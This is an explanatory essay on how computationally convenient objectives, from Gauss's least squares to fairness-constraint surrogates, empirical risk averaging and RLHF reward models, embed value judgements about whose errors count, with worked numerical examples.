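# How computational convenience shapes the values AI systems optimize

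## How a convenient formula can carry a value judgement

Engineers build most current AI systems by training them. They choose a formula that turns a system's behaviour into a single number, called the objective, and a computer then adjusts the system in many small steps to raise or lower that number. Researchers call the objective a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it. Most losses measure some kind of error. Spam filters, medical risk scores, social media feeds and chatbots are all built this way.

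An objective ranks outcomes, so it contains value judgements. If a bank trains a credit model to minimize its total number of mistakes, a mistake about one applicant counts as much as a mistake about any other. If a company trains a chatbot to maximize the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, the formula fixes how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. Such judgements about what matters, or how much, are normative commitments, and they follow from using the formula whether or not anyone intended them.

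An objective also has to be tractable, meaning that people can easily compute it, differentiate it, prove things about it and find data for it. The tractable formula is often not the one closest to what people care about, and anyone who chooses it for convenience also adopts the value judgements built into it.

### What an objective does in training

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides any optimization problem into decision variables, an objective and constraints. Its simplest example from machine learning is fitting a straight line to data. The decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, and the objective is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data points. There are no constraints, because the slope and intercept can be any real numbers. A large neural network has the same structure but has billions of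 adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of two.

Write θ for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where η is a small step size. The computer repeats this for batch after batch of examples. The objective therefore reaches the system only through its slope, and a formula with no usable slope cannot train anything by this method. The plain count of wrong answers has that defect: a tiny change in one parameter usually flips no answer at all, so the count stays flat, and engineers replace it with a smooth surrogate, an easier function optimized in place of the one people care about.

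Operations researchers have a stricter notion of replacing a hard problem with an easier one, called relaxation. In the definition Laufer and colleagues use, a minimization problem Q relaxes a problem P if every option allowed in P is also allowed in Q, and Q's objective is never higher than P's on those options. The best value in Q is then a lower bound on the best value in P. But the option that achieves it may not be allowed in P, or may do badly on P's objective. "Optimal" now means best for Q rather than best for P, and Laufer and colleagues count it as a fault to report the answer to the relaxed problem as optimal without mentioning the relaxation.

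### Four senses of "tractable"

Theoretical computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance, even in the worst case, in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's size. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Hardness results that had assumed the conjecture lost that support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). NP-hardness still stands because it never depended on the conjecture.

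A problem's formal complexity doesn't settle whether it is practical to compute. Finding the best possible settings for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but laboratories train networks every day because they only need good settings. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of examples is polynomial but useless on a billion examples. When an exact answer would take too much computation, an approximation algorithm may guarantee an answer within a stated factor of the best. Laufer and colleagues warn that people who use methods without such a guarantee can end up far from the best answer without knowing it.

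A formula can also be convenient because its mathematics is easy. It may have simple derivatives, a solution that fits on one line, or a theorem that describes how it behaves. This can matter a great deal to the person writing the proof or designing the method, even when a computer could also handle a harder one.

In the last sense, a formula is convenient because its data is easy to obtain. A delivery company planning its routes can assume the same average fuel consumption for every truck instead of measuring how consumption varies with speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. Laufer and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes, which they take from Obermeyer's research group. A risk score applied to about 200 million Americans a year helped to decide who received extra medical care. Its designers had trained it to predict future health costs, which were already in billing records, whereas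 measuring need would have required a clinical assessment. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the score directed fewer of them to extra help.

### Squared error and absolute error

The oldest well-documented choice between a convenient formula and an alternative concerns how to summarize a set of different numbers. Suppose a single number c has to represent the observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. One rule picks the c that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Another picks the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute errors, which are the distances between c and each observation.

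The derivative of the sum of squared errors, Σ(xᵢ − c)², is −2Σ(xᵢ − c), which is zero when the errors above and below c cancel. That happens at the mean, 50/5 = 10. Each observation pulls on c in proportion to its distance from c. At c = 10, the observation 40 pulls upwards with strength 30, and the other four pull downwards with strengths 9, 8, 7 and 6, which also add up to 30.

With absolute errors, an observation's pull on c does not depend on its distance from c. Raising c slightly increases the distance to each observation below it and reduces the distance to each observation above it by the same amount. The total distance is therefore smallest when equal numbers of observations lie on each side of c, which happens at the median, 3. If the last observation were 400, the mean would jump to 82, but the median would still be 3.

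A third rule makes the largest single error as small as possible. It picks the point halfway between the extremes, 20.5.

| Chosen value | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (median) | 41 | 1,375 | 37 |
| 10 (mean) | 60 | 1,130 | 30 |
| 20.5 (midpoint) | 91.5 | 1,681.25 | 19.5 |

Each rule is best by its own measure. That would be a technicality if the numbers were readings of a star's position, but suppose they are the kilometre marks of five households along a road, and c is the site of a clinic. The median minimises total travel but leaves one household 37 kilometres away. The midpoint brings that household to within 19.5 kilometres but puts the other four at least 16.5 kilometres away. The mean falls between the two, and we can't determine by arithmetic which of the three is right.

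All three rules choose the value that minimizes the sum of the absolute errors, each raised to a power p. Setting p = 1 gives the median, p = 2 gives the mean, and as p grows without limit the answer approaches the midpoint. Sheynin (2014) points out this limit in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, when discussing the method's first publication. The exponent therefore sets how much the worst error counts relative to the rest.

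That first publication was Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1805 work on the orbits of comets. Millet reproduces the passage in *La méthode des moindres carrés*. Legendre wrote that with more equations than unknowns, some arbitrariness in distributing the errors is unavoidable. He wanted to keep the extreme errors within the narrowest possible limits, and recommended least squares as the most general and exact principle available and the easiest to apply. He also thought it set up a kind of equilibrium that stops the extremes from dominating. His formula does not quite match his aim, because the midpoint rule gives the narrowest limits for the extreme errors, and least squares only tends in that direction. For errors that looked too large to accept, Legendre proposed throwing out the equations behind them, and he noted that this took little work because it only meant leaving some terms out of the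 sums. Without the 40, the mean of the observations is 2.5.

Carl Friedrich Gauss, who said he had used the principle since 1795, also appealed to ease. In his 1809 Latin treatise, which Millet quotes, he called it the simplest of the available principles and complained that the others led to extremely complicated calculations.

Gauss gave his fuller defence in a memoir that he presented at Göttingen in February 1821 and published in 1823. Pierre-Simon Laplace had measured the uncertainty of an observation by its average absolute error; Gauss proposed the average squared error. According to David (1998), in *Early Sample Measures of Variability*, Gauss recognized that his measure was arbitrary but answered that Laplace's was equally arbitrary and "less suited to analytic study". He was openly using mathematical ease as a reason to choose between two arbitrary standards. Sheynin adds that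 Gauss called the square the simplest measure of its type and mentioned other advantages without specifying them. Gauss also said, according to Sheynin, that Laplace's criterion allowed practical calculation only when the errors followed the normal distribution, the bell curve.

Gauss also had an argument based on values. David reports that Gauss considered a small error made twice preferable to a single error twice the size. Squaring the errors builds in this preference, because two errors of size 1 add up to 2, while one error of size 2 counts as 4. With absolute errors, both cases total 2. For an astronomer this is a mild preference about instruments, but when applied to the households on the road, it is a view about how to spread a burden between people.

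Squared deviations were easier to use in theory, but absolute deviations were easier to compute by hand. For that reason, Gauss suggested two measures built on absolute deviations when he turned in 1816 to measuring how widely observations scatter. David finds that statisticians were still recommending the average absolute deviation in 1945 because it was easy to compute. Saying that one measure won because it was "tractable" therefore explains little without specifying whether that means easier theory or easier arithmetic.

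Least squares can also be justified on grounds other than convenience. The best-known argument assumes that errors are independent and follow the normal distribution. The logarithm of the probability of the data then equals a constant minus a multiple of the sum of squared errors, so the values that minimize that sum also make the data most probable. Many historians have called Gauss's 1809 version of this argument circular, but Magnus (2021), in *Gauss on Least-Squares and Maximum-Likelihood Estimation*, defends it as correct within narrow restrictions that Gauss knew he was imposing. The same reasoning supports the rival rule of minimizing absolute error when errors follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The lecture notes *Relationship between Error, Loss Function and Maximum Likelihood* derive this result and describe the minimization as "typically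 tricky".

Gauss's 1823 defence of least squares no longer assumes that errors follow a bell curve. He showed that, among all estimates that are weighted sums of the observations and are right on average, least squares has the smallest variance (the average squared error around the truth). This holds whatever the shape of the errors, provided that they are independent and equally variable. The result, now called the Gauss–Markov theorem, depends heavily on two of its conditions. It covers only weighted sums with fixed weights, which excludes the median from comparison with the mean, and it ranks estimates by squared error. *The Method of Least Squares*, an annotated bibliography of the early proofs, records that critics accused Gauss of begging the question, since he assumed that the importance of an error grows with its square.

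How well the mean performs depends on the data. Laplace worked out in 1818 that, for large samples and symmetric errors, the median is more precise than the mean whenever the density of errors at zero exceeds 1/(2σ), where σ is their standard deviation. For normal errors, that density is only about 0.4/σ, so the mean is more precise. A little contamination can reverse such rankings. David reports that, for estimating σ, the average absolute deviation is only 88 per cent as efficient as the standard deviation when the errors are perfectly normal, but becomes the better choice once 0.8 per cent of the observations come from a distribution three times as wide.

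### Combining the welfare of several people

In the example of the households on the road, choosing an error measure already meant choosing how to combine different people's interests. Economists call a formula that does this a welfare function, and Laufer and colleagues note that modellers often borrow one when they combine several goals into a single objective. Suppose uᵢ measures how well off person i is under some option. The sum rule, which utilitarians favour, picks the option with the highest total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The minimum rule picks the option under which the worst-off person does best, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. The product rule picks the option with the highest product of the numbers. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where each number is a person's gain over having no agreement, and it makes sense only if all the numbers are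 positive.

Two people and three options are enough to make the rules disagree.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

The rules also require different information. The sum requires a common unit. Doubling Person 2's welfare scores changes the totals to 12, 13 and 12, so Y overtakes X even though nobody's situation has changed. Rescaling one person's scores doesn't change the product rule's ranking, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor, but that rule requires a meaningful zero. The minimum requires a way to tell whether one person is worse off than another.

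The sum suits gradient training because its gradient is the sum of the individual gradients, which a computer can estimate from a small random sample of people. The minimum depends on one person, whom the sample may well miss. The product can be handled like the sum, because maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing its logarithm, which is a sum. Computational convenience therefore favors both the sum and the product over the minimum.

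A designer can also take a value out of the objective and impose it as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to just meet a constraint. For example, a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats but otherwise maximizes profit will build only that minimum. They compare a private transport firm that maximizes profit subject to a required level of access with a public agency that maximizes access subject to a budget. Both formulas include access and money, but they can leave poorer neighbourhoods with very different services.

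### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many of the sharpest questions about combining people's judgements arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives a reply y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), so that the preferred replies tend to score higher. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Finally, they train the assistant, a policy π that gives the probability of each possible reply, to raise the average of r(x, y) minus λ times a KL penalty. The penalty is the average, over the policy's own replies, of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is the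 model at the start of this stage. It discourages the policy from moving away from π₀, and λ sets how strongly. The best policy under the combined formula has a simple closed form.

Convenience shapes this training method at several points. Raters find it easier to compare replies than to score them on a scale. Giving each reply a single score means training has one quantity to increase, even where the raters disagreed.

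### Who has argued that technical choices carry values

Some philosophers and computer scientists defend the claim that a convenient formula can carry a value judgement, though they mean rather different things by it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel rejected the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem of aligning AI and choose the values later. How a system is built may affect which values its builders can put into it. For instance, training that maximizes accumulated reward fits more easily with moral theories that score outcomes than with theories that start from duties or rights.

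Laufer and colleagues come closest to addressing how a formula can carry a value judgement. They write that defining a loss is a choice with particular priorities and commitments, and that people sometimes make it by picking a loss that is "computationally easy to work with". However, they say this in passing and draw most of their cases from logistics and management, so the remark is only a lead for studying how machine learning researchers choose their objectives.

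Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, study how one type of model displaces another across a whole field. Their example is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which became dominant after winning the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Deep learning does best with plentiful data and computing power, and its success led researchers to judge all models under those conditions, which favoured deep learning again. Dotan and Milli argue that the new standards were value-laden because they favoured the centralization of power in organizations with large resources, with some harm to privacy and the environment. They cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power behind landmark results doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. An objective could become entrenched in the same way if a field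 that measures progress by average error keeps rewarding methods that minimize it.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a related pattern, in which a research idea wins because it suits the chips and software of its day, whatever its merits. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences to see how researchers justified their work. Performance, generality and efficiency came up constantly. About 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

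Work from 2026 extends the argument to science and medicine. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, holds that adopting machine learning can commit scientists to subtle choices of method that affect what their science aims at. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, ask why a medical-imaging researcher would adapt a large pretrained model instead of training a new one. Researchers mainly say that adapting a model needs less data. Baxter and Germani add reasons that researchers are less likely to mention in papers, such as faster research and a model name that readers will recognize. They suggest reasons that somebody might have and trace how those reasons connect, which produces good hypotheses about motives but cannot show which motive moved any particular researcher.

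### Telling convenience apart from other reasons

None of these papers is meant to show both that people chose a given formula because it was convenient and that the choice changed what a system does. Showing this requires answering four questions.

1. What reason for adopting the formula did its adopters put on record?
2. What does the formula commit its users to: whose errors count, what may be traded for what, how are disagreements settled?
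3. What would a better-justified alternative look like, and how much more would it cost in computing, mathematics or data?
4. When somebody tries the alternative, how much does the system's measured behaviour change?

A formula alone cannot show why its designer chose it. Laufer and colleagues point out that a careless designer and a cynical one can leave out the same value and write identical equations, so only evidence from outside the model can tell them apart. Finding out whether the choice of formula changes a system's behaviour takes an experiment, or at least a calculation, because a real difference in principle may have no effect in practice. For example, the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, but both are 3 for the observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two also match for any other symmetric data.

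The fact that a widely used formula is tractable is almost no evidence that people use it for that reason. Almost every formula in wide use is tractable, since people cannot use the others, so a formula that spread purely on its merits would be tractable too.

At least three explanations besides convenience should be considered each time. The formula may simply work better, as the mean does when errors are normally distributed. It may follow from a theory that people accept for independent reasons. The order of events is evidence against this explanation for the first adoption of least squares, since Legendre's method succeeded immediately in 1805 and the proofs came afterwards. Many followed, and *The Method of Least Squares* describes an 1877 list of 408 works on the theory of errors. Finally, the tools may already exist. Dotan and Milli point to graphics chips that speed up the matrix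 multiplications in neural networks, and to free software from Google and Facebook that made such networks far easier to build. Tools are also a kind of convenience, but people develop them for whatever is already popular, so they can keep a formula in use long after the original reason for it has gone.

Faster computation helps to separate these explanations for the use of squared error. In 1805, fitting a line by absolute error was laborious. A laptop now does it in moments, yet squared error remains a common default. Ease of calculation can explain why astronomers adopted squared error, but it cannot explain why analysts today don't switch. The reason could be the theory behind squared error, its good results on well-behaved data, or only that software offers it first.

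## Fairness constraints replaced by easier approximations

Banks and courts use classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A typical classifier gives each case a score and outputs "approve" if the score is above zero. The obvious objective is to minimize the number of wrong answers, but that number changes only in jumps, when a score crosses zero, so it lacks the slope that gradient training needs.

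### From counting mistakes to smooth losses

Engineers therefore train classifiers on surrogate losses instead of the number of mistakes. Nock and Menon (2020), in *Supervised Learning*, attribute this change to tractability and remark that the many papers proposing new losses since then have seldom given any other reason.

Two popular surrogates are the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). The margin m is the score, with its sign flipped if the right answer is no, so a positive margin always means a correct answer.

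| Margin | Mistakes | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 1 | 5.01 | 6.0 |
| −0.1 (narrowly wrong) | 1 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 (narrowly right) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 3 (confidently right) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The logistic loss counts the confident mistake almost seven times as heavily as the narrow one, and the hinge loss between five and six times. This can change who gets a wrong answer. Suppose an adjustment raises one applicant's margin from −5 to −4, which leaves the answer wrong, but lowers nine other applicants' margins from 0.1 to −0.1. The logistic loss falls by 0.99 for the first applicant and rises by 0.10 for each of the other nine. The total loss falls, so training favours the adjustment even though it adds nine mistakes.

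The logistic loss has a better defence than convenience. Nock and Menon point to properness. A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. The logistic loss is proper once the score t is converted to a probability by the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so a model trained on it estimates probabilities as well as classifying cases. It is also Fisher consistent, which means that with unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any case, minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of mistakes. Real models can't score every case freely, so they must get some wrong, and how the surrogate weights different errors influences which ones.

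### Demographic parity and the covariance constraint

A second substitution happens when designers also want a classifier to treat groups fairly. One common criterion, demographic parity, requires the classifier to give a positive result at the same rate in each group. In practice, designers limit the gap between the rates. If a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

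Researchers disagree about whether parity is the right goal. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) repeats the known objection that parity rules out even a perfect classifier whenever the correct answers are correlated with group membership. In *Fairness Constraints* (2015), Zafar, Valera and colleagues consider parity attractive when the training data records biased past decisions, but suggest other criteria when reliable correct answers exist. A designer who has settled on parity must still work out how to train for it.

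Zafar and colleagues started from the "80% rule", which is closely related to parity and supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, the lower group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80 per cent of the higher group's. The researchers gave two reasons why the rule is hard to use in training. First, it is not a convex function of the model's parameters. (A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point.) Second, it is flat, like the count of mistakes, because the rates don't change until somebody crosses the decision boundary.

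They replaced the rule with what they called a "tractable proxy", the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of those values, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the boundary, positive on the yes side. Training minimizes the usual loss while keeping the covariance within the range −c to c. For a linear classifier this constraint is convex, and Zafar and colleagues noted that it does not make training more complex. The finished classifier also does not need anyone's group as an input, which is a legal advantage because using group membership in a decision can itself count as discrimination.

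The adopters of the covariance constraint stated their reason for using it, but it reflects a different idea of equality from the constraint it replaced. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average scores. Limiting it therefore does not directly control how many people in each group receive a positive decision.

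If four applicants in Group A score 3, 2, 1 and −6, and four in Group B score 6, −1, −2 and −3, both groups average zero, so the covariance between group and score is zero. But a classifier that approves loans for positive scores accepts three people from Group A and only one from Group B. Group B's one high score offsets its three negative scores in the average, but it leads to only one loan. Adding a constant to every score can also change who is accepted without changing the covariance.

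| Added to every score | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Equal rates don't always imply a covariance near zero either, although Zafar and colleagues wrote that they do when the training set is large enough. In the middle row, raising the top score in Group B from 8.5 to 12.5 changes no decision but moves the covariance to −0.25, and copying the eight applicants a million times would not change that. Zafar and colleagues did acknowledge that they had only observed the link between covariance and rates in data. In their experiments on census incomes and bank marketing, a tighter limit on covariance brought the rates closer together.

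### How unfair the resulting classifiers were

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined four such relaxations in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They proved that the two linear ones, the covariance constraint and a near-identical constraint from Michele Donini's group, ignore the intercept, the constant added to every score, as in the table above.

The third approximation, from a later paper by Zafar's group, replaces the step with a bent line. It follows the true gap more closely, but it is hard to optimize, with no guarantee of finding the best solution. The fourth, by Yongkai Wu and colleagues, encloses the gap between an upper and a lower bound, so a classifier that satisfies both is guaranteed to keep the gap within a set tolerance. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both bounds for any tolerance up to 1.13. A gap between two rates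 can never exceed 1, so any tolerance that could be met on that dataset was too loose to limit the gap.

They then trained classifiers on six real datasets, requiring the two linear methods to reach a relaxed gap of exactly zero. They used both linear models and more flexible ones with curved boundaries, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the true gap on test data in percentage points, with the error rate in brackets. SearchFair is their own method. The last column shows the error rate from giving everyone the same answer.

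| Dataset and model | No constraint | Covariance constraint | SearchFair | Same answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos), linear | 25 (16%) | 21 (16%) | 2 (19%) | 0 (48%) |
| Adult (US incomes), linear | 25 (19%) | 0 (24%) | 0 (24%) | 0 (24%) |
| Adult, flexible | 21 (18%) | 20 (18%) | 1 (24%) | 0 (24%) |
| Dutch census, flexible | 16 (19%) | 13 (20%) | 2 (23%) | 0 (48%) |
| COMPAS (rearrest), flexible | 20 (32%) | 12 (35%) | 7 (40%) | 0 (46%) |
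| Communities and Crime, flexible | 67 (14%) | 45 (20%) | 2 (32%) | 0 (34%) |
| German credit, flexible | 5 (25%) | 6 (25%) | 5 (25%) | 0 (29%) |

On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a celebrity is smiling, the covariance constraint barely reduced the gap between men and women. Yet the relaxed measure was 0.02 for the covariance-constrained classifier and 0.42 for SearchFair's, which made SearchFair's classifier look much less fair even though it was much fairer by the real measure.

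Flexible models did worse on most of the datasets. Lohaus and colleagues explain that such a model can satisfy a linear constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which changes an average but hardly affects the rates.

SearchFair still trains on a convex surrogate, but it measures the true gap after each round of training. It adds a signed fairness penalty with weight w to the loss, so a small w leaves one group favoured and a large w favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with w, so it must be zero somewhere between those values. SearchFair looks for that point by halving the interval ten times, training a new model each time.

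SearchFair's results are weaker on Adult and on Communities and Crime. On Adult, its error equals that of a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone. On Communities and Crime, its error is only two points lower than that of a constant answer, and parity of this kind helps nobody on either dataset. The results on CelebA and the Dutch census are convincing because SearchFair nearly closed the gap while adding three or four points of error.

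Tuning also caused some of the unfairness. In these experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose each model's other settings for accuracy alone. When they instead chose the fairest settings among those with acceptable accuracy, the linear relaxations became about as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with linear models. Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness. This is a reasonable objection to the constraint, but a practitioner who checked the true gap while tuning would have avoided many of the bad results in the table.

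### The case for relaxations

The usual argument for relaxing a fairness constraint is speed. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu et al., 2018) stresses that convex surrogates turn the whole task into a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The exact alternative, mixed-integer programming, searches over the discrete decisions directly. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) reports that mixed-integer programming scales poorly to large datasets and that surrogates remain the dominant approach.

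Song and colleagues also provide the strongest theoretical defence so far. They study the logistic loss combined with a linear fairness penalty of weight w, the penalty version of the covariance constraint. For a person with given features, let η be the probability that the correct answer is yes, q the probability that the person belongs to Group A, and π Group A's share of the population. If the objective is the true error rate plus a penalty on Group A's advantage in acceptance rates, the best rule is to say yes when

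η − w(q − π) > 1/2

Minimizing the surrogate gives a score whose logistic transform is exactly η − w(q − π), so the decisions are the same. This result holds only if w stays below a limit that depends on the data. A logistic transform always lies between 0 and 1, so if w puts η − w(q − π) outside that range for some people, the surrogate has no minimum and their scores diverge to infinity. In a simulation where the limit was about 1.18, performance on the true objective fell steeply once w exceeded it.

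This theorem is compatible with the failures that Lohaus and colleagues found. It covers models that can give any score to any person, and it shows that the surrogate solves the penalized problem for a given w. It doesn't identify the w that produces equal rates, and setting the covariance to zero is not a reliable way to find it. The choice of w mattered in Song and colleagues' test on 150,000 credit records, which compared how often a classifier caught future defaulters among borrowers under 25 and among older ones. Without a penalty, the two rates differed by about 13 points. As w rose, the difference shrank and then grew again, as one would expect from a signed penalty that overshoots.

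Another defence is that engineers can correct the decisions after training. In the example of the eight applicants, a cutoff of 1.5 for Group A and −1.5 for Group B accepts two people from each. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) applies such a correction to a stricter criterion, which requires the groups to have equal rates of both correct and mistaken approvals. Finding the best correction within a chosen tolerance is an easily solved linear problem. But separate cutoffs require the classifier to know each applicant's group, and one attraction of the covariance constraint was that it avoided this requirement.

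### Whether newer methods close the gap

Some current methods still constrain something other than the decisions. Boosting builds a classifier in rounds and gives each training example a new weight in every round. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) limits how far those weights can differ between groups. The paper acknowledges that this constrains the training examples rather than the classifier's predictions, and that fairer predictions may follow but are "not a formal guarantee".

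Other researchers have made the surrogate itself more accurate. Yao and colleagues attributed much of the inaccuracy to people far from the decision boundary, whose scores can dominate an average. They proposed a surrogate based on the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1, so that an extreme score counts as roughly one yes or one no. With this surrogate, the optimization problem is no longer convex.

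In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) tested whether fairness limits imposed on a smooth surrogate for a model's decisions also hold for the decisions themselves. They trained a neural network on the Adult data and a linear model on law school records, requiring the lower group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher group's. With an ordinary sigmoid as the surrogate, the trained models fell well short of the target. When the curve was 50 times steeper, so it closely resembled a step, the models met the target almost exactly. This result is supported by a proof that if every surrogate value lies within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap in rates exceeds the surrogate gap by at most γ. The covariance surrogate has no such bound because it uses scores that can be arbitrarily large,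 and Khatti and colleagues found it hard to work out which limit on covariance corresponds to a desired ratio of rates.

On Adult, their network met the 80 per cent rule with about 81 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is not directly comparable with SearchFair's, because the two teams prepared the data differently and the 80 per cent rule is looser than the exact parity that led SearchFair to give a constant answer on the same dataset. Khatti and colleagues report that training with these constraints takes slightly more computation than ordinary training, but less than the repeated runs needed to tune a penalty.

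## Averaging errors over all examples

A fairness constraint limits what training may do, but the loss that training lowers is still, in most systems, an average over the training examples. With n examples, the averaged loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the error that a model with parameters θ makes on input xᵢ, whose right answer is yᵢ. Researchers call the practice of minimizing this number empirical risk minimization (ERM). If the examples fall into groups, and group g has n_g examples and an average loss of L_g, the same number equals Σ (n_g/n) L_g, so each group's weight is its share of the data. The best-studied alternative is the worst-group loss, max L_g, which is the average error of whichever group the model serves worst.

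### Why the average is easy to optimize

A computer can estimate the gradient of the averaged loss from a small random batch, as it can for a sum of people's welfare. Any single estimate may be off, but the estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average.

A maximum over groups lacks this property. Suppose half of Group A's examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1, while every example in Group B has a loss of 0.4. Group A is worse off, with an average loss of 0.5. Now draw one example from each group and take the larger loss. It is 1 in half of the draws and 0.4 in the other half, so it averages 0.7, while the larger of the two group averages is 0.5. In half of the draws, training would also reduce Group B's loss, even though Group A is worse off. Larger batches shrink this error without removing it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) write in *Distributionally Robust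 Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that one family of earlier methods fails for worst-group training because it lacks an unbiased gradient.

Averaging also needs less data, since nobody has to record each example's group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes labelling every example by group as costly human work. Many online services never ask for their users' demographic details.

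### From Wald's minimax to Vapnik's empirical risk

Worst-case objectives are older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald described a statistical procedure by its risk, meaning its expected loss under each possible state of the world. He studied the minimax rule, which picks the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. Wald took the maximum over states that the statistician cannot tell apart in advance, and the worst-group loss takes it over groups of people instead.

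The theory behind ERM started instead from the goal of minimizing risk, which Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) defined as the expected loss on a new case drawn from the same unknown source as the training data. Because the source is unknown, ERM minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Vapnik asked whether the model with the lowest training average approaches the lowest possible risk as the data grow, and how fast. His answer for classifiers was that, with high probability, the true error rate is at most the training error rate plus a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the flexibility of the family of models. He did not argue for the expectation over other ways of summarizing losses.

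Vapnik (2000) recalls in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that practitioners since the perceptron, a learning machine of the 1960s, had regarded minimizing training errors as "self-evident" and in no need of justification. His only objection was that some other principle might predict new cases better, and he was not concerned with who bears the errors.

Neither Vapnik nor the practitioners he describes gave ease of computation as their reason for averaging. Averaging followed from the goal of making few errors on a random new case, which is sensible for Vapnik's own test problem, reading handwritten postal codes. His convergence argument favours the average over the maximum only when some groups are small, because only a group's own examples show how well a model serves it. When every group has plenty of examples, each group's training loss is close to its true loss, so the largest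 training loss is also close to the largest true loss. Ease of computation may have helped averaging spread from reading postal codes to problems involving people, but Vapnik's two works are not evidence of that.

### Whose errors count

Suppose one group supplies 90 per cent of the data and another supplies 10 per cent, and a developer must choose between two models.

| | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Averaged loss | Worst-group loss |
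|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.150** | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.164 | **0.20** |

Model 1 has the lower average error, but the worst-group rule selects Model 2. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 would reduce the error for each member of the smaller group by 0.40 and raise it for each member of the larger group by 0.06. The larger group has nine times as many members, so for each reduction of 0.40 in the smaller group, error in the larger group would rise by a total of 0.54. If the smaller group supplied more than about 13 per cent of the data, Model 2 would have the lower average error, even though both models would treat each person exactly as before.

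Minimizing the average loss gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data. That share may differ from the group's share of the population, or of the people the system will affect. If a company trains a speech recognizer on recordings from its first customers, an accent rare among them gets little weight, however common it is elsewhere.

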